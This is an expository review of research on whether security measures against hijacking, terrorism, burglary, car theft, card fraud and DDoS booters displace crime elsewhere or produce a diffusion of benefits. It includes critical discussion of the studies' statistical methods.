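After the attacks of September 11, 2001, rich countries spent heavily on protecting targets at home, and many people expected terrorists to shift to poorer countries that couldn't afford the same protection. Enders and Sandler (2005), in *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, looked for this shift in data from 1968 to 2003. They allowed for two earlier changes, the rise of religious fundamentalist terrorism from late 1979 and the end of the Cold War in late 1991, and tested for both a temporary and a lasting change after September 11.

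They found no general move from rich countries to poor ones. The share of incidents in low-income countries fell from 74 percent in the nine quarters before the attacks to 57 percent in the nine quarters after, the opposite of what people expected. Incidents in which Americans died or were injured were an exception. They rose from 2.6 to 9.4 a quarter, and most of the increase was in low-income countries.

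Differences between regions were larger, as the average number of incidents per quarter shows.

| Region | Nine quarters before September 11 | Nine quarters after |
|---|---|---|
| Western Hemisphere | 12.3 | 5.3 |
| Africa | 9.4 | 2.4 |
| Europe | 6.3 | 10.8 |
| Asia | 7.8 | 13.0 |
| Middle East | 4.8 | 15.0 |

Using the statistical model, Enders and Sandler found a lasting increase in attacks on US targets in the Middle East, and in attacks with American casualties in both the Middle East and Asia. They interpreted this as displacement. They argued that terrorists could attack Americans in their own home regions, where they had supporters and did not have to cross a fortified border. In their view, homeland security had protected the United States without necessarily protecting Americans abroad.

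This is a reasonable interpretation, but the evidence for it is thin. The study had almost no data on countries' homeland security spending, so its model includes only a marker for the period after September 11, which also captures everything else that changed. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, which gave people in the region new grievances and put more Americans within their reach. The data exclude attacks on occupying troops but include the kidnapping of foreign workers in Iraq. The regional pattern also only partly fits the theory. Attacks rose in Europe, which had tightened its security, and fell in Africa, which was much less able to afford new defenses. The fall in the Western Hemisphere covers Latin America as well as the United States.

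Enders and Sandler also looked for changes in attack methods in "After 9/11: Is It All Different Now?" According to the summary in the University of Alabama's *Working Papers > Terrorism*, the total number of incidents had changed little, but hostage-taking had become a smaller share of all attacks and bombings a larger share of the deadly ones. They also used a procedure that estimates from the data when a series changed, and it found earlier dates, in the mid-1970s and the 1990s. This is a useful precaution because researchers who choose September 2001 in advance as the date of a change will often find one.

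### Other explanations for the same pattern

The sudden fall in hijackings is the firmest result in this literature. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in a textbook on research design, explain that an immediate effect is easier to interpret than a delayed one because a longer delay allows more alternative explanations. The evidence linking the increase in assassinations to the fortification of embassies is much weaker in this respect, since the increase emerged only in the long run.

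The detectors, the airport police and the agreement with Cuba were introduced at nearly the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the detectors. This is less of a problem for measuring displacement, because all three measures made hijacking less attractive and any of them could have led hijackers to switch to other attacks. A greater problem is that kidnappings may have risen for an unrelated reason. If guerrillas in one country started kidnapping foreign executives for ransom in 1973, the model would count those kidnappings as substitutes for hijackings, even if the guerrillas had never considered hijacking a plane.

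The starting date makes this worse. Enders and Sandler's data begin in 1968, when the hijacking wave also began. The twenty quarters before the detectors therefore cover the worst of the wave, and the model has no ordinary period to compare with the later years. Its estimate of the detectors' effect will tend to include any part of the decline that would have happened anyway, and any kind of attack that was becoming more common during the 1970s will look like a substitute. Landes's data include the quiet years from 1961 to 1967, so they don't have this defect, but they omit kidnappings.

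Small numbers are another difficulty, because when a typical quarter has only a few assassinations, a single group's campaign can shift the average. Enders and Sandler counted incidents by quarter because shorter periods would have contained too many zeros. Some of their series were still so sparse that they needed a different statistical model, and in a few cases the two models gave different results.

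Researchers who test many series will also find some effects by chance. With six policies and five kinds of attack, there are thirty possible effects, and one or two would appear significant at the usual 5 percent threshold even if none of the policies did anything. The regional study tested for both a temporary and a lasting change in four kinds of incident in six regions. That makes 48 tests, of which two or three should look significant by chance. Chance doesn't explain a change as large as the one in the Middle East, but it could explain the marginal results, which is a reason to ignore them.

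Enders and Sandler took their counts from ITERATE, a database compiled from newspapers and broadcasts around the world. Newspapers rarely miss a hijacking, but they are more likely to report a telephoned threat when their editors are interested in terrorism. Some of the increase in threats and hoaxes after the Libya raid could therefore be an increase in reporting.

ITERATE also covers only transnational terrorism, meaning attacks that involve people or interests from more than one country, so it misses some displacement. A hijacker who gave up on planes and robbed an American bank would not appear in the data, and neither would a group that stopped besieging foreign embassies and began shooting local police officers. The restriction can also make it look as if a group has switched tactics when it hasn't, because a group that had always kidnapped local businessmen would enter the data the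 first time it took a foreign one. *Domestic Versus Transnational Terrorism* (Enders, Sandler and Gaibulloev, 2010) separated the two kinds of incident in another database and found that sudden changes in domestic terrorism had lasting effects on transnational terrorism, but not the other way around. Some of the kidnappings that followed the detectors could therefore have grown out of local conflicts.

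Finally, time-series data on attacks don't show who carried them out. The budget model describes one group that shifts its resources, while the data combine fugitives, extortionists and organized groups worldwide. Dugan and colleagues later found that antihijacking policies reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but not by terrorists, which makes it hard to say who could have switched to political kidnapping. In *The Strategic Calculus of Terrorism*, Clauset, Heger and colleagues (2010) object more generally to the habit of explaining changes in tactics by what governments do. They argue from a study of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict that competition between groups, public opinion and political events also affect whether groups turn to terrorism.

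Repeated studies have not settled the question. A systematic review of five studies found an average of 6.8 more non-hijacking attacks per period after airport security increased, but according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, four of the five used data from 1968 to 1988. Those four are closer to repeated analyses of one observation than to independent confirmations.

Hijackings fell sharply, and other hostage-taking rose in the same years. Some of that rise was probably substitution, since the theory predicts it and the embassy results suggest something similar. But these data can't show whether the substitute attacks numbered a quarter of the hijackings prevented or exceeded them.

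### Travelers who switched to the road

Studies of the 1973 screening rule have no comparison group, because the rule left no American airport unscreened. The government tightened airport security again in 2002, airport by airport. In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) used the resulting differences between airports to study substitution by ordinary passengers.

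Before September 11, airlines screened about 5 percent of checked bags. Congress then required them to screen every bag by the end of 2002. Chicago O'Hare began in September and Los Angeles in late October, while many other airports waited until the last days of December. The authors compared how many passengers started their journeys at airports that had begun screening and at those that had not. Their second comparison group was passengers changing planes, who took the same flights but had checked their bags elsewhere. If an airport had lost business for another reason, such as a bad local economy, connecting traffic might have fallen as well.

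Baggage screening cut the number of passengers starting their journeys by about 6 percent, and by about 9 percent at the fifty busiest airports. It had no significant effect on connecting passengers. Ticket prices and flight schedules didn't explain the decline. On trips of less than 500 miles from the busiest airports, where driving is a realistic alternative, the number fell by about 16 percent.

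A modest inconvenience seems to have been enough to reduce demand for flying. Blalock and colleagues estimated that a typical one-way trip cost a traveler $330, counting a $180 fare and six hours valued at $25 each. An extra half hour at the airport would add $12.50, or 3.8 percent. Earlier research suggested that a 1 percent rise in the cost of flying reduces demand by at least 1.6 percent, which implies a fall of about 6 percent, close to what they observed. The half hour is an assumption, because they had no direct measurement of the delay. Even so, the calculation shows how a small added cost can lead people to switch when they have a good substitute, as most of these travelers did because they already had a car.

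Driving is more dangerous than flying, and the same authors had earlier estimated that every million fewer boardings led to about 15 more road deaths. They calculated that baggage screening had prevented 3.2 million trips in the last quarter of 2002, averaging 2.7 boardings each, which implies about 129 additional deaths. They called this a very rough approximation. It is probably too high for that quarter because it applies the full reduction to all passengers, although 33 of the fifty busiest airports had no announced starting date and may have begun screening only at the very end of December. The figure is better understood as an estimate for a quarter in which every airport screened bags.

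A count of terrorist incidents would not include these deaths, and the formula Nh(1 − dr) also omits them because the people who switched were not attackers. These deaths are a separate harm caused by the measure, and it is unknown how long that harm lasted. The paper predicted that passengers would return as airports installed better equipment and delays got shorter, but it could not test this because almost every airport was screening bags from early 2003, which left too few unscreened airports for comparison.

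## Studies of individual hijackings and terrorist groups

Worldwide counts can't show whether the people who stopped hijacking planes were the ones who started taking hostages elsewhere. To get closer to an answer, criminologists have studied the timing and motives of individual hijackings and followed groups that had already attacked aircraft. They have generally found less displacement than Enders and Sandler did in the worldwide series, though some of their samples are too small to rule out displacement.

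### Days between hijackings

Dugan and colleagues collected records of 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide between 1931 and 2003. The records up to 1985 were detailed enough to separate hijackers by motive, and the main analysis covered 826 of those attempts. They classified an attempt as terrorist if it matched an entry in a terrorism database and the hijackers made political, economic, religious or social demands.

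Their main method was survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Here the outcome was the number of days from one hijacking attempt to the next. The method estimates the hazard, roughly the chance that the next attempt comes on a given day if it hasn't come already:

h(Y) = λ₀(Y) exp(β₁Policies + β₂MajorPurpose + β₃Context)

Y is the number of days until the next attempt, and λ₀ is a baseline hazard that the model leaves unspecified. The β terms measure how much the policies in force, the hijacker's purpose and the circumstances of the flight raise or lower that baseline. A coefficient of −0.7 multiplies the hazard by exp(−0.7), or about 0.5. If attempts otherwise came at a steady rate, this would double the average wait between them.

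Dugan and colleagues treated the metal detectors, the airport police and the agreement with Cuba as one policy. Their coefficients imply the following changes in the hazard.

| Hijacking attempts | Number | Change after early 1973 | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| From US airports | 265 | −80% | −90% to −58% |
| From other airports | 556 | −48% | −65% to −22% |
| Diverted to Cuba | 272 | −62% | −84% to −11% |
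| Non-terrorist | 700 | −63% | −74% to −47% |
| Terrorist | 123 | −47% | −76% to +17% |

Hijackings from foreign airports became less frequent too. As in Landes's study, there is no sign that hijackers kept out of American airports went abroad instead, though tighter security elsewhere could have hidden such a shift. The weaker screening rule of January 1972 applied only to US airports, yet the hazard fell by about 40 percent at foreign airports and did not fall at American ones. Something other than the rule must have been changing at the same time, and the same could be true of 1973.

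The last row of the table is a weak basis for Dugan and colleagues' conclusion that the policies did not reduce terrorist hijackings. There were so few terrorist cases that only an estimated fall of about 49 percent or more would have been statistically significant, and the estimate was 47 percent. If the policies had cut terrorist hijackings by 40 percent, the test would have detected it only about a third of the time. Dugan and colleagues acknowledged that the gap between the two groups of hijackers gave only "weak support" for the idea that terrorists responded less. Even if both groups had responded equally, a gap that large would appear by chance about two times in five.

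Only five of the terrorist hijackings in the data began in the United States, so nearly all began at airports that installed detectors on different dates from US airports. Dugan and colleagues still found no significant effect when they tried later starting dates for the policy, but no single date fits dozens of countries.

The data are more informative about who could have switched to political violence. Even if all 123 terrorist hijackings took place after 1967, they would have averaged fewer than two a quarter. Enders and Sandler's estimates imply almost 19 extra hostage-takings and assassinations a quarter. Terrorist hijackers could have accounted for all of those only if each prevented hijacking led to about ten replacements. The true number of political hijackers was probably higher, since nearly half of the 826 cases fitted none of the three recorded purposes (terrorism, extortion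 and a trip to Cuba). Terrorist hijackings may also have been concentrated in the early 1970s. But much of the fall in hijackings was among people who wanted transport or money, few of whom are likely to have taken up assassination.

Screening may also have prevented hijackings by people who would have copied a successful one. Dugan and colleagues found that the next attempt came sooner after a cluster of successful hijackings, but not after a cluster of attempts in general. They cite a 1986 study by Robert Holden, who estimated that each successful US hijacking for transport led to 0.75 further attempts, and each successful extortion hijacking led to two. The new attempts were of the same type as the hijacking they followed, which is consistent with the criminologists' view that offenders make small variations on a familiar crime.

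After early 1973, the estimated chance that a hijacking from a US airport would succeed fell from 30 percent to 5 percent. If every success inspires two more attempts, as Holden found for extortion hijackings, one attempt leads to an average chain of 2.5 attempts at the old success rate and about 1.1 at the new one, counting the first. A checkpoint that only made hijackers fail could therefore have prevented many later attempts, including some at airports with no checkpoint.

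### Groups that had already attacked aircraft

The criminologist Henda Hsu has tested displacement in terrorism more often than anyone else in this literature. In *Unstoppable?* (2011), Hsu examined whether terrorists changed their weapons, targets or type of attack after three measures reduced the opportunity to attack. Hsu found that in most cases they did not.

Hsu and Robert Apel later studied only groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed metal detectors. This excludes unrelated attackers, whose attacks could look like substitution in the worldwide series. They compared each kind of attack before and after the detectors, using the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which, unlike Enders and Sandler's data, includes domestic attacks.

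The study looked for shifts to other attack methods, target types and weapons, and found displacement toward some alternatives and diffusion of benefits to others. Freilich and LaFree (2015), in *Criminology Theory and Terrorism*, describe the findings as partial support for the view that removing opportunities reduces terrorism. The groups with the most reason to switch did so to some extent, but metal detectors did not push all their violence into new forms.

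One weakness of the design is that the GTD starts in 1970, which leaves only three years of data before the detectors were introduced, all of them during the hijacking wave. Another is that groups split, run out of money and lose members to prison. If several of the groups were in decline by 1975, their bombings and kidnappings would fall along with their hijackings, which would look like diffusion of benefits and make any displacement harder to see.

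Following individual attackers would help, but Freilich and LaFree explain that researchers rarely can, because police may record a political assassination as an ordinary homicide and most active terrorists won't give interviews.

In a study that Freilich and LaFree summarize, Argomaniz and Vidal-Diez examined six Spanish initiatives against the Basque separatist group ETA. The results mostly supported a backlash, in which government action provokes more attacks, as earlier research on the IRA in Northern Ireland had found. A backlash can be mistaken for displacement because violence rises after a new measure in both cases, but a group that attacks out of anger is adding to its violence rather than moving it. Police could reduce a backlash by acting less harshly, but that would not prevent displacement.

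### Did hardened targets suffer deadlier attacks?

Attackers who don't switch may use more force against the same target. According to the University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017), Hsu and David McDowall tested this with attacks on aviation and US diplomatic targets from 1970 to 2001. They found that tighter security did not lead to more attacks that killed or injured someone other than the terrorists.

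This finding is reassuring about the fortified embassies, where Enders and Sandler had found fewer sieges but more assassinations. But it doesn't settle how much harm the remaining attacks did, because Hsu and McDowall counted an attack that wounds one person the same as one that kills hundreds.

By contrast, *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets* reports that militants used suicide attacks more often against well-protected targets, and that these attacks succeeded more often there. Its data cover 1970 to 2016 and, depending on the analysis, between 22,000 and 170,000 attacks. The two findings can both be right, because Hsu and McDowall compared the same kinds of target before and after they became harder, while the larger study compared hard targets with soft ones. Military bases differ from markets in more than their protection, and militants may send suicide bombers to bases because they value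 the target. The larger study also covers fifteen more years.

Some displacement happens before any attack takes place. *Exploring the Continuum of Lethality*, a study of militant Islamists in Europe, found that they almost completely avoided particularly well-protected targets and were more ambitious about targets early in their planning than later. A plotter might begin with a parliament building and settle for a street market. The GTD leaves out plots that never reach the stage of an attack, so it would include only the attack on the market. Most of the data that researchers have used to test for displacement does not capture this kind of switching.

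### American targets abroad after September 11

Enders and Sandler had only nine quarters of data after September 11 when they concluded that attacks on Americans had shifted toward the Middle East and Asia. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, used a longer period, from 1994 to 2013, and modeled attacks inside the United States together with attacks on US targets abroad. Both fell significantly, whereas attacks abroad should have risen if domestic security had pushed attackers overseas.

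They explain this by noting that most anti-American groups are fighting local conflicts and mainly attack non-American targets in their own countries. Only a handful have carried out operations in another country. Tighter American borders closed off an option that most groups were not using, so those groups had no attacks to replace.

This explanation is plausible, but it limits what we can learn about displacement from the result. A group that never planned to attack New York can't be displaced from it. Many attackers inside the United States were domestic extremists, such as the animal-rights arsonists who burned American laboratories, and had equally little reason to go abroad. The test would be informative about displacement only if the data included enough attackers with a real choice between the two locations.

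In *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad*, Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2020) found that the share of attacks on US targets abroad that killed anyone rose from 23 percent before October 2001 to about 64 percent afterward. Excluding attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan, the rise was 18 percentage points, which was still statistically significant. Attacks on non-American targets, which served as a comparison series, showed no significant change.

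The number of fatal attacks can therefore rise while the total number of attacks falls. If attacks fell from 100 to 50 while the fatal share rose from 23 to 64 percent, fatal attacks would increase from 23 to 32. At that higher share, total attacks would have to fall by about 64 percent to keep the number of fatal attacks level. This helps to reconcile the two literatures, because Enders and Sandler found their clearest increase in incidents with American casualties, while Hsu and colleagues found a decrease in all attacks on US targets.

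The cause of the change is less clear. Hsu and colleagues suggest that tighter security may have left only the most lethal attacks worth the effort, which would be a form of displacement toward higher relative harm. They also call the result a backlash. The comparison series suggests that a worldwide trend toward deadlier terrorism is an unlikely explanation, but it can't separate the effects of security measures from those of the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. More than half of the increase disappears when those two countries are left out, so the wars probably explain much of it.

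### Animal-rights and environmental extremists

*An Explicit Consideration of Unintended Consequences from Counterterrorism Policy* (Safer-Lichtenstein, 2017) examined government efforts against eco-terrorism over several years, then checked for changes in non-terrorist actions by both terrorist and non-terrorist groups. It used the Eco-Incidents Database, which also records lesser crimes by animal-rights and environmental activists. A database limited to terrorist attacks would miss a switch from arson to breaking windows.

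Safer-Lichtenstein found no evidence of displacement, and several of the government actions produced a diffusion of benefits. *Incorporating Ideas of Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, an earlier University of Maryland thesis with the same data and results, points out that if laws against terrorism also reduce ordinary crime by people who aren't terrorists, a police force that counts only terrorist attacks will underestimate what those laws achieve.

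*An Evaluation of Displacement and Diffusion Effects on Eco-Terrorist Activities* (Yang and Jen, 2017) tested whether Operation Backfire, a successful police crackdown on radical environmental and animal-rights groups, pushed attacks into neighboring areas. The study found that attacks did not move to those areas, which instead benefited from the crackdown.

Both studies contradict the idea that committed extremists always find another way, but neither is a good test of what happens when one target becomes harder to attack. Police crackdowns and anti-terrorism laws threaten attackers whatever their target, and people in prison can't switch to another one. The economists' budget model also predicts little displacement when police drain a group's resources, so these results would challenge it more if they came from a measure such as better locks on laboratories.

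### The Campbell review

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) tried to gather all the evidence on whether counterterrorism works. Their review, *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, was written for the Campbell Collaboration, which promotes systematic reviews of social policy. They searched more than 20,000 works on terrorism and found 354 that hinted at an evaluation. On closer reading, 80 seemed to contain one, 21 made at least a minimal test of whether a measure had worked, and 10 used a moderately rigorous method. Three of those 10 were medical studies, on smallpox vaccination, nerve agents and anthrax tests, which left 7.

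Those 7 studies contained 86 separate findings, so the evidence looks broader than it is. The economists Enders, Sandler and Cauley wrote four of the seven in various combinations, once with Eric Im. The review's estimate of 6.8 extra attacks of other kinds comes entirely from those four, because the only other study of airport security was Landes's. Lum and colleagues caution that their averages are only illustrative.

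Airport security was associated with an average of 6.3 fewer hijackings per period. When Lum and colleagues combined hijackings with all the other outcomes, the average change was a fall of 0.96 (95 percent interval from a fall of 2.91 to a rise of almost 1), which was not statistically significant. They wrote that the beneficial and harmful effects canceled each other out.

That average doesn't measure the net change in terrorism. Suppose detectors reduce hijackings by 10 and increase kidnappings, sieges and assassinations by 4 each, so terrorism rises by 2 incidents. If four papers report the fall in hijackings and one paper reports each of the three increases, the equally weighted average of the seven findings is −4, which looks like a success. The average depends on how often researchers published each finding, whereas the net change is the sum of the changes across all types of attack.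 The review also had to mix monthly and quarterly data, short-run and long-run effects, and overlapping outcomes such as kidnappings and incidents with deaths. Its combined figure can't establish that the displaced share was near zero or near 1.

The review also weakens the case for substitution at embassies. Across all the findings on embassy security and the protection of diplomats, the average effect was −0.45 incidents, with an interval from −2.17 to 1.27. Lum and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of attack rose or fell, so the shift from sieges to assassinations that Enders and Sandler reported in 1993 has little support from other findings.

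CrimeSolutions later used the review to rate airport screening as "Promising," but only for reducing hijackings. None of the studies behind that rating covers security introduced since 2001.

### Why the findings conflict

The worldwide and group-level studies count replacements differently. If a group formed in 1975 and took hostages on the ground because airports were now secure, its attacks would appear in Enders and Sandler's series but not in Hsu and Apel's, which followed only groups that had already attacked aviation. Studies of existing groups can therefore miss replacement attacks by new groups, while worldwide studies can count unrelated attacks as displacement. A government that wants to know the total harm needs to consider both errors, because hostage-taking by a new group is just as harmful.

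The length of the study period also affects what a study can detect. A group may need several years to learn a new method, which favors long studies. But over ten or fifteen years, wars begin and organizations collapse, making it harder to attribute any change to a checkpoint. Enders and Sandler studied nine quarters after September 11 and could have captured a surge that had faded by 2013. Hsu and colleagues' longer period is better for measuring a lasting change, but it would average out a short one.

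Small attack counts make the disagreement look sharper than it is, because researchers often report the lack of a significant increase as a lack of displacement. Suppose a set of groups carries out an average of 4 kidnappings a quarter, and metal detectors then stop one of their hijackings each quarter. If the groups replace every prevented hijacking with a kidnapping, the average rises to 5. If kidnappings otherwise occur at random, a standard test that compares three years before the detectors with three years after would detect this complete displacement only about one time in five. To detect it four times in five, researchers would need nearly eighteen years of data on each side of the change, and few terrorist groups last that long.

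## Evaluations of crime prevention and online enforcement

Terrorist attacks are too rare for most tests of displacement, but a large city can record thousands of burglaries and robberies a year. Criminologists also usually know which streets received better locks, cameras or extra patrols, so they can compare those streets with others over the same months. For some online crime, researchers can also count attacks week by week as police close the services used to launch them.

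### Measuring displacement with a buffer and a control

The usual design uses three areas. The treated area receives the measure. The buffer area surrounds it and is where displaced crime is most likely to go. The control area is similar to the treated area but far enough away that the measure shouldn't affect it, so it indicates what would have happened without the measure.

Suppose a town fits better locks in one neighborhood and counts burglaries for a year before and a year after.

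| Area | Burglaries before | Burglaries after |
|---|---|---|
| Treated (A) | 200 | 120 |
| Buffer (B) | 300 | 290 |
| Control (C) | 1,000 | 900 |

Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed a measure in 2003 called the weighted displacement quotient, which compares the change in the buffer with the change in the treated area, both relative to the control:

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. Here the numerator is 0.322 − 0.300 = 0.022 and the denominator is 0.133 − 0.200 = −0.067, so the quotient is about −0.33.

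We get the same result by estimating what would have happened without the locks. Burglary fell by 10 percent in the control area, so we would expect 180 burglaries in the treated area and 270 in the buffer. The treated area had 60 fewer than expected and the buffer had 20 more, so the displaced share is one third. If the measure reduced crime in the treated area, the quotient equals −d, where d counts only replacements in the buffer. A positive quotient means diffusion of benefits, and a quotient below −1 means that more crime moved than the measure prevented.

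Without the control area for comparison, an analyst in this example would have reported a small diffusion of benefits, because burglaries in the buffer fell from 300 to 290.

If the buffer is too narrow, burglars may go past it. If it is ten times as large, it will have about 2,700 burglaries in a normal year, and chance alone will typically move that number by about 50, enough to hide the 20 displaced ones. If displaced burglars end up in the control area, the locks will look more effective than they were.

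### What the reviews count

The most widely cited review is by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009). They started with more than 200 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in particular situations. They found 102 that allowed some check for displacement or diffusion of benefits, many of which made several checks. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the checks and diffusion in 27 percent. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, breaks the results down by type.

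| What might change | Checks | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offense | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion was as common as displacement overall only because nearly half the checks were about place. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared 28 percent of the time and diffusion 17 percent. Criminologists often cite the overall figures as evidence that the two are equally common, but that conclusion is better supported for offenders who might move nearby than for those who might change their target or method.

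These percentages also don't measure how much crime was displaced. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains, so a few extra thefts could count as much as a large increase in crime. Only 13 of the studies had enough data to compare the amount of crime displaced and prevented. In those, on average, less crime moved to other places than was prevented. Police also miss some displacement, such as when a burglar turns to shoplifting or internet fraud, which victims seldom report.

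A later review by CREST, a British research center on security threats, found signs of displacement in 38 of 69 studies published up to March 2021. That is 55 percent, which is higher than the earlier figures, but much of the difference could come from counting studies instead of checks. If each check has a 26 percent chance of finding displacement, a study that makes three independent checks has about a 60 percent chance of finding it at least once. CREST also reports diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for it and concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement. That comparison is doubtful, because researchers may be more likely to write about diffusion once they have noticed it.

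CREST found very few cases of switching between targets, methods or types of offender. In one, burglaries of homes fell and burglaries of businesses rose after a scheme to mark household property. In another, after security was tightened at the port of Rotterdam, the type of offender changed as cocaine traffickers began to rely on port employees who could bypass the checks.

Crime might also move farther than these buffers reach. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep, Weisburd and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies of measures covering areas larger than a few blocks. They found 43 studies, none randomized, and could combine the results of 20. Crime fell significantly in the treated areas, and there was no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

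### Jersey City and Bogotá

Most of the studies in these reviews were designed to test whether a measure worked, and researchers checked for displacement afterward. In the 1990s, researchers in Jersey City, New Jersey, designed a study to look for displacement itself. They knew of no one who had done this before, according to *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (2010). They chose one site with concentrated drug and violent crime and another known for street prostitution. Police worked both sites intensively but left the neighboring buffer areas alone. *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2006) reports that observers made more than 6,000 visits of 20 minutes each to the sites and their buffers. Researchers also interviewed offenders.

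Crime did not move into the buffer areas, which benefited from the policing nearby. Interviews suggest that one reason was that sellers saw other corners as belonging to someone else, and working there could be dangerous. Although the study is best known for finding no displacement of place, Weisburd and colleagues also found some displacement of method, as some offenders stayed where they were and changed how they worked to avoid the police. The new methods were often more complicated, which may have reduced the number of offenses. The study covered only two sites, both of them markets that depend on customers knowing where to go, so it provides little evidence about crimes such as burglary.

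The largest trial found evidence of the opposite. In 2016 the city of Bogotá let researchers randomly assign 1,919 stretches of street to extra policing, better city services such as lighting and cleanup, both, or neither. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports that police nearly doubled their time on 756 of those streets for eight months, adding 77 minutes a day to the usual 92. The researchers looked for changes on almost 78,000 other streets within 250 meters. Earlier studies had mostly looked about 150 meters away, according to J-PAL's *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia*.

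The best estimate was that the two measures prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, while total crime in the city rose by about 800, or 2 percent. That implies roughly 900 extra crimes elsewhere and a displaced share of about 9, which is hard to believe. The share is a ratio of two very uncertain numbers, and neither the 100 nor the 800 was statistically significant. The extra crimes amount to about one for every 86 nearby streets over eight months. Officers took the added patrol time from other streets, but each patrol area had about 130 streets, so the others lost only a minute or so each per day.

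The trial shows that the policy had little or no net benefit. In the version published in 2021, Blattman and colleagues ruled out a total reduction in crime of more than 2 percent. The trial also suggests that earlier, smaller studies could have missed displacement. The typical trial of this kind had fewer than 30 high-crime spots in each group, too few to detect a slight increase spread over many surrounding streets.

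With direct effects and spillovers combined, property crimes rose by about 990 and violent crimes fell by about 177. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who sees a police officer still wants money and can walk to the next street, whereas someone who avoids a fight may no longer want one an hour later.

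Other Latin American evidence is more favorable. *Hot spots policing in a high crime environment*, a trial in Medellín, found that extra patrols reduced car theft both on the treated streets and at nearby hot spots, with no sign of displacement. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (Carvalho and Guerra, 2025) studied 3,423 police roadblocks in Fortaleza, Brazil, each lasting five or six hours. On average, a roadblock reduced violent crime by 35 percent. Crime rose by 6 percent just after the police left, then fell below its usual level two and three days later. It did not seem to move to streets within 1.5 kilometers. The police deliberately varied the time and place of the roadblocks, so a robber who avoided one street could not know whether the next was safer. Bogotá's patrols, by contrast, returned to the same streets every day for eight months.

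### Hidden trackers and known trackers

Lojack, a small radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car, provides a cleaner test of whether it matters that offenders can see the protection. In the United States, installers hid it and put no sign on the car, and only a small share of owners bought one, so thieves couldn't avoid the cars that had it.

*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that car theft fell sharply where the Lojack tracking system became available, while other crimes hardly changed. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, theft fell by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles. Some of the decline may have had other causes, but a general fall in crime would have reduced other offenses too. The steady level of other crimes also suggests that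 car thieves did not switch to burglary. Because a car with Lojack is no less likely to be stolen than the cars around it, Ayres and Levitt count the whole reduction in theft as a benefit to people other than the buyer.

In Mexico, Lojack came installed in certain new Ford models, and only in some states, so thieves could learn which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that thefts of the equipped cars fell by 48 percent, but thefts of the same models rose in states where Ford had not installed the device. Gonzalez-Navarro concludes that a tracker protects other people's cars only when thieves don't know which cars have one. The comparison is unusually informative because the technology was the same in both countries, though the car markets and the police also differed.

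### Gas and bank cards

The best-known evidence that people may not switch methods even when they easily could comes from suicide. British homes once used coal gas, which contained carbon monoxide. During the 1960s and early 1970s, new manufacturing processes and then natural gas removed it from the supply. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, found that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides were rising in most of Europe.

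Suicides using domestic gas fell from about 2,370 a year to about 20, while suicides by all other means rose by only about 325. Even if all of those replaced gas suicides, the displaced share was about 0.14. The gas industry was not trying to prevent suicide, so its change was less likely to be a response to the suicide rate. Emergency medicine and other things also improved over those years, but it is hard to see why they would have helped so much more in Britain than in neighboring countries.

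Other methods remained available to almost everyone, so switching can't have required much money or skill. Clarke and Mayhew argue that gas had a combination of features that no other method shared, and that many people no longer intended to kill themselves once the option they had in mind was gone. Suicide is not an attack on anyone else, so we should be careful about extending the result to people who want to rob or kill others. Still, the result rules out the idea that anyone determined enough to do something so extreme will always find another way.

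Card fraud shows the opposite pattern. British banks replaced magnetic stripes and signatures with chips and PINs, which shoppers had to use by early 2006. According to APACS, then the British payments trade body, losses from lost and stolen cards fell from about £114 million in 2004 to £54 million in 2008. Fraud committed without presenting a card, mostly by phone and internet, rose from about £151 million to £328 million over the same period. Fraud abroad also grew, because many foreign shops and cash machines still accepted the stripe. Total card fraud losses rose from about £505 million to £610 million.

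Some of that increase would have happened without displacement, because online shopping was growing fast. But the chip protected only one way of using a card number, and thieves could use the same stolen data elsewhere with little new skill. By contrast, some decades earlier, before online shopping existed, stricter identity checks in Sweden greatly reduced check fraud with no sign of displacement to other crimes, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

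### Closing DDoS-for-hire sites

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. People without technical skill can buy these attacks through "booters," websites that sell subscriptions starting at a few dollars a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock rivals out of online games. Police have repeatedly closed booters, and researchers can measure the effect with honeypots, which are computers set up to look vulnerable and record attempts to use them in attacks.

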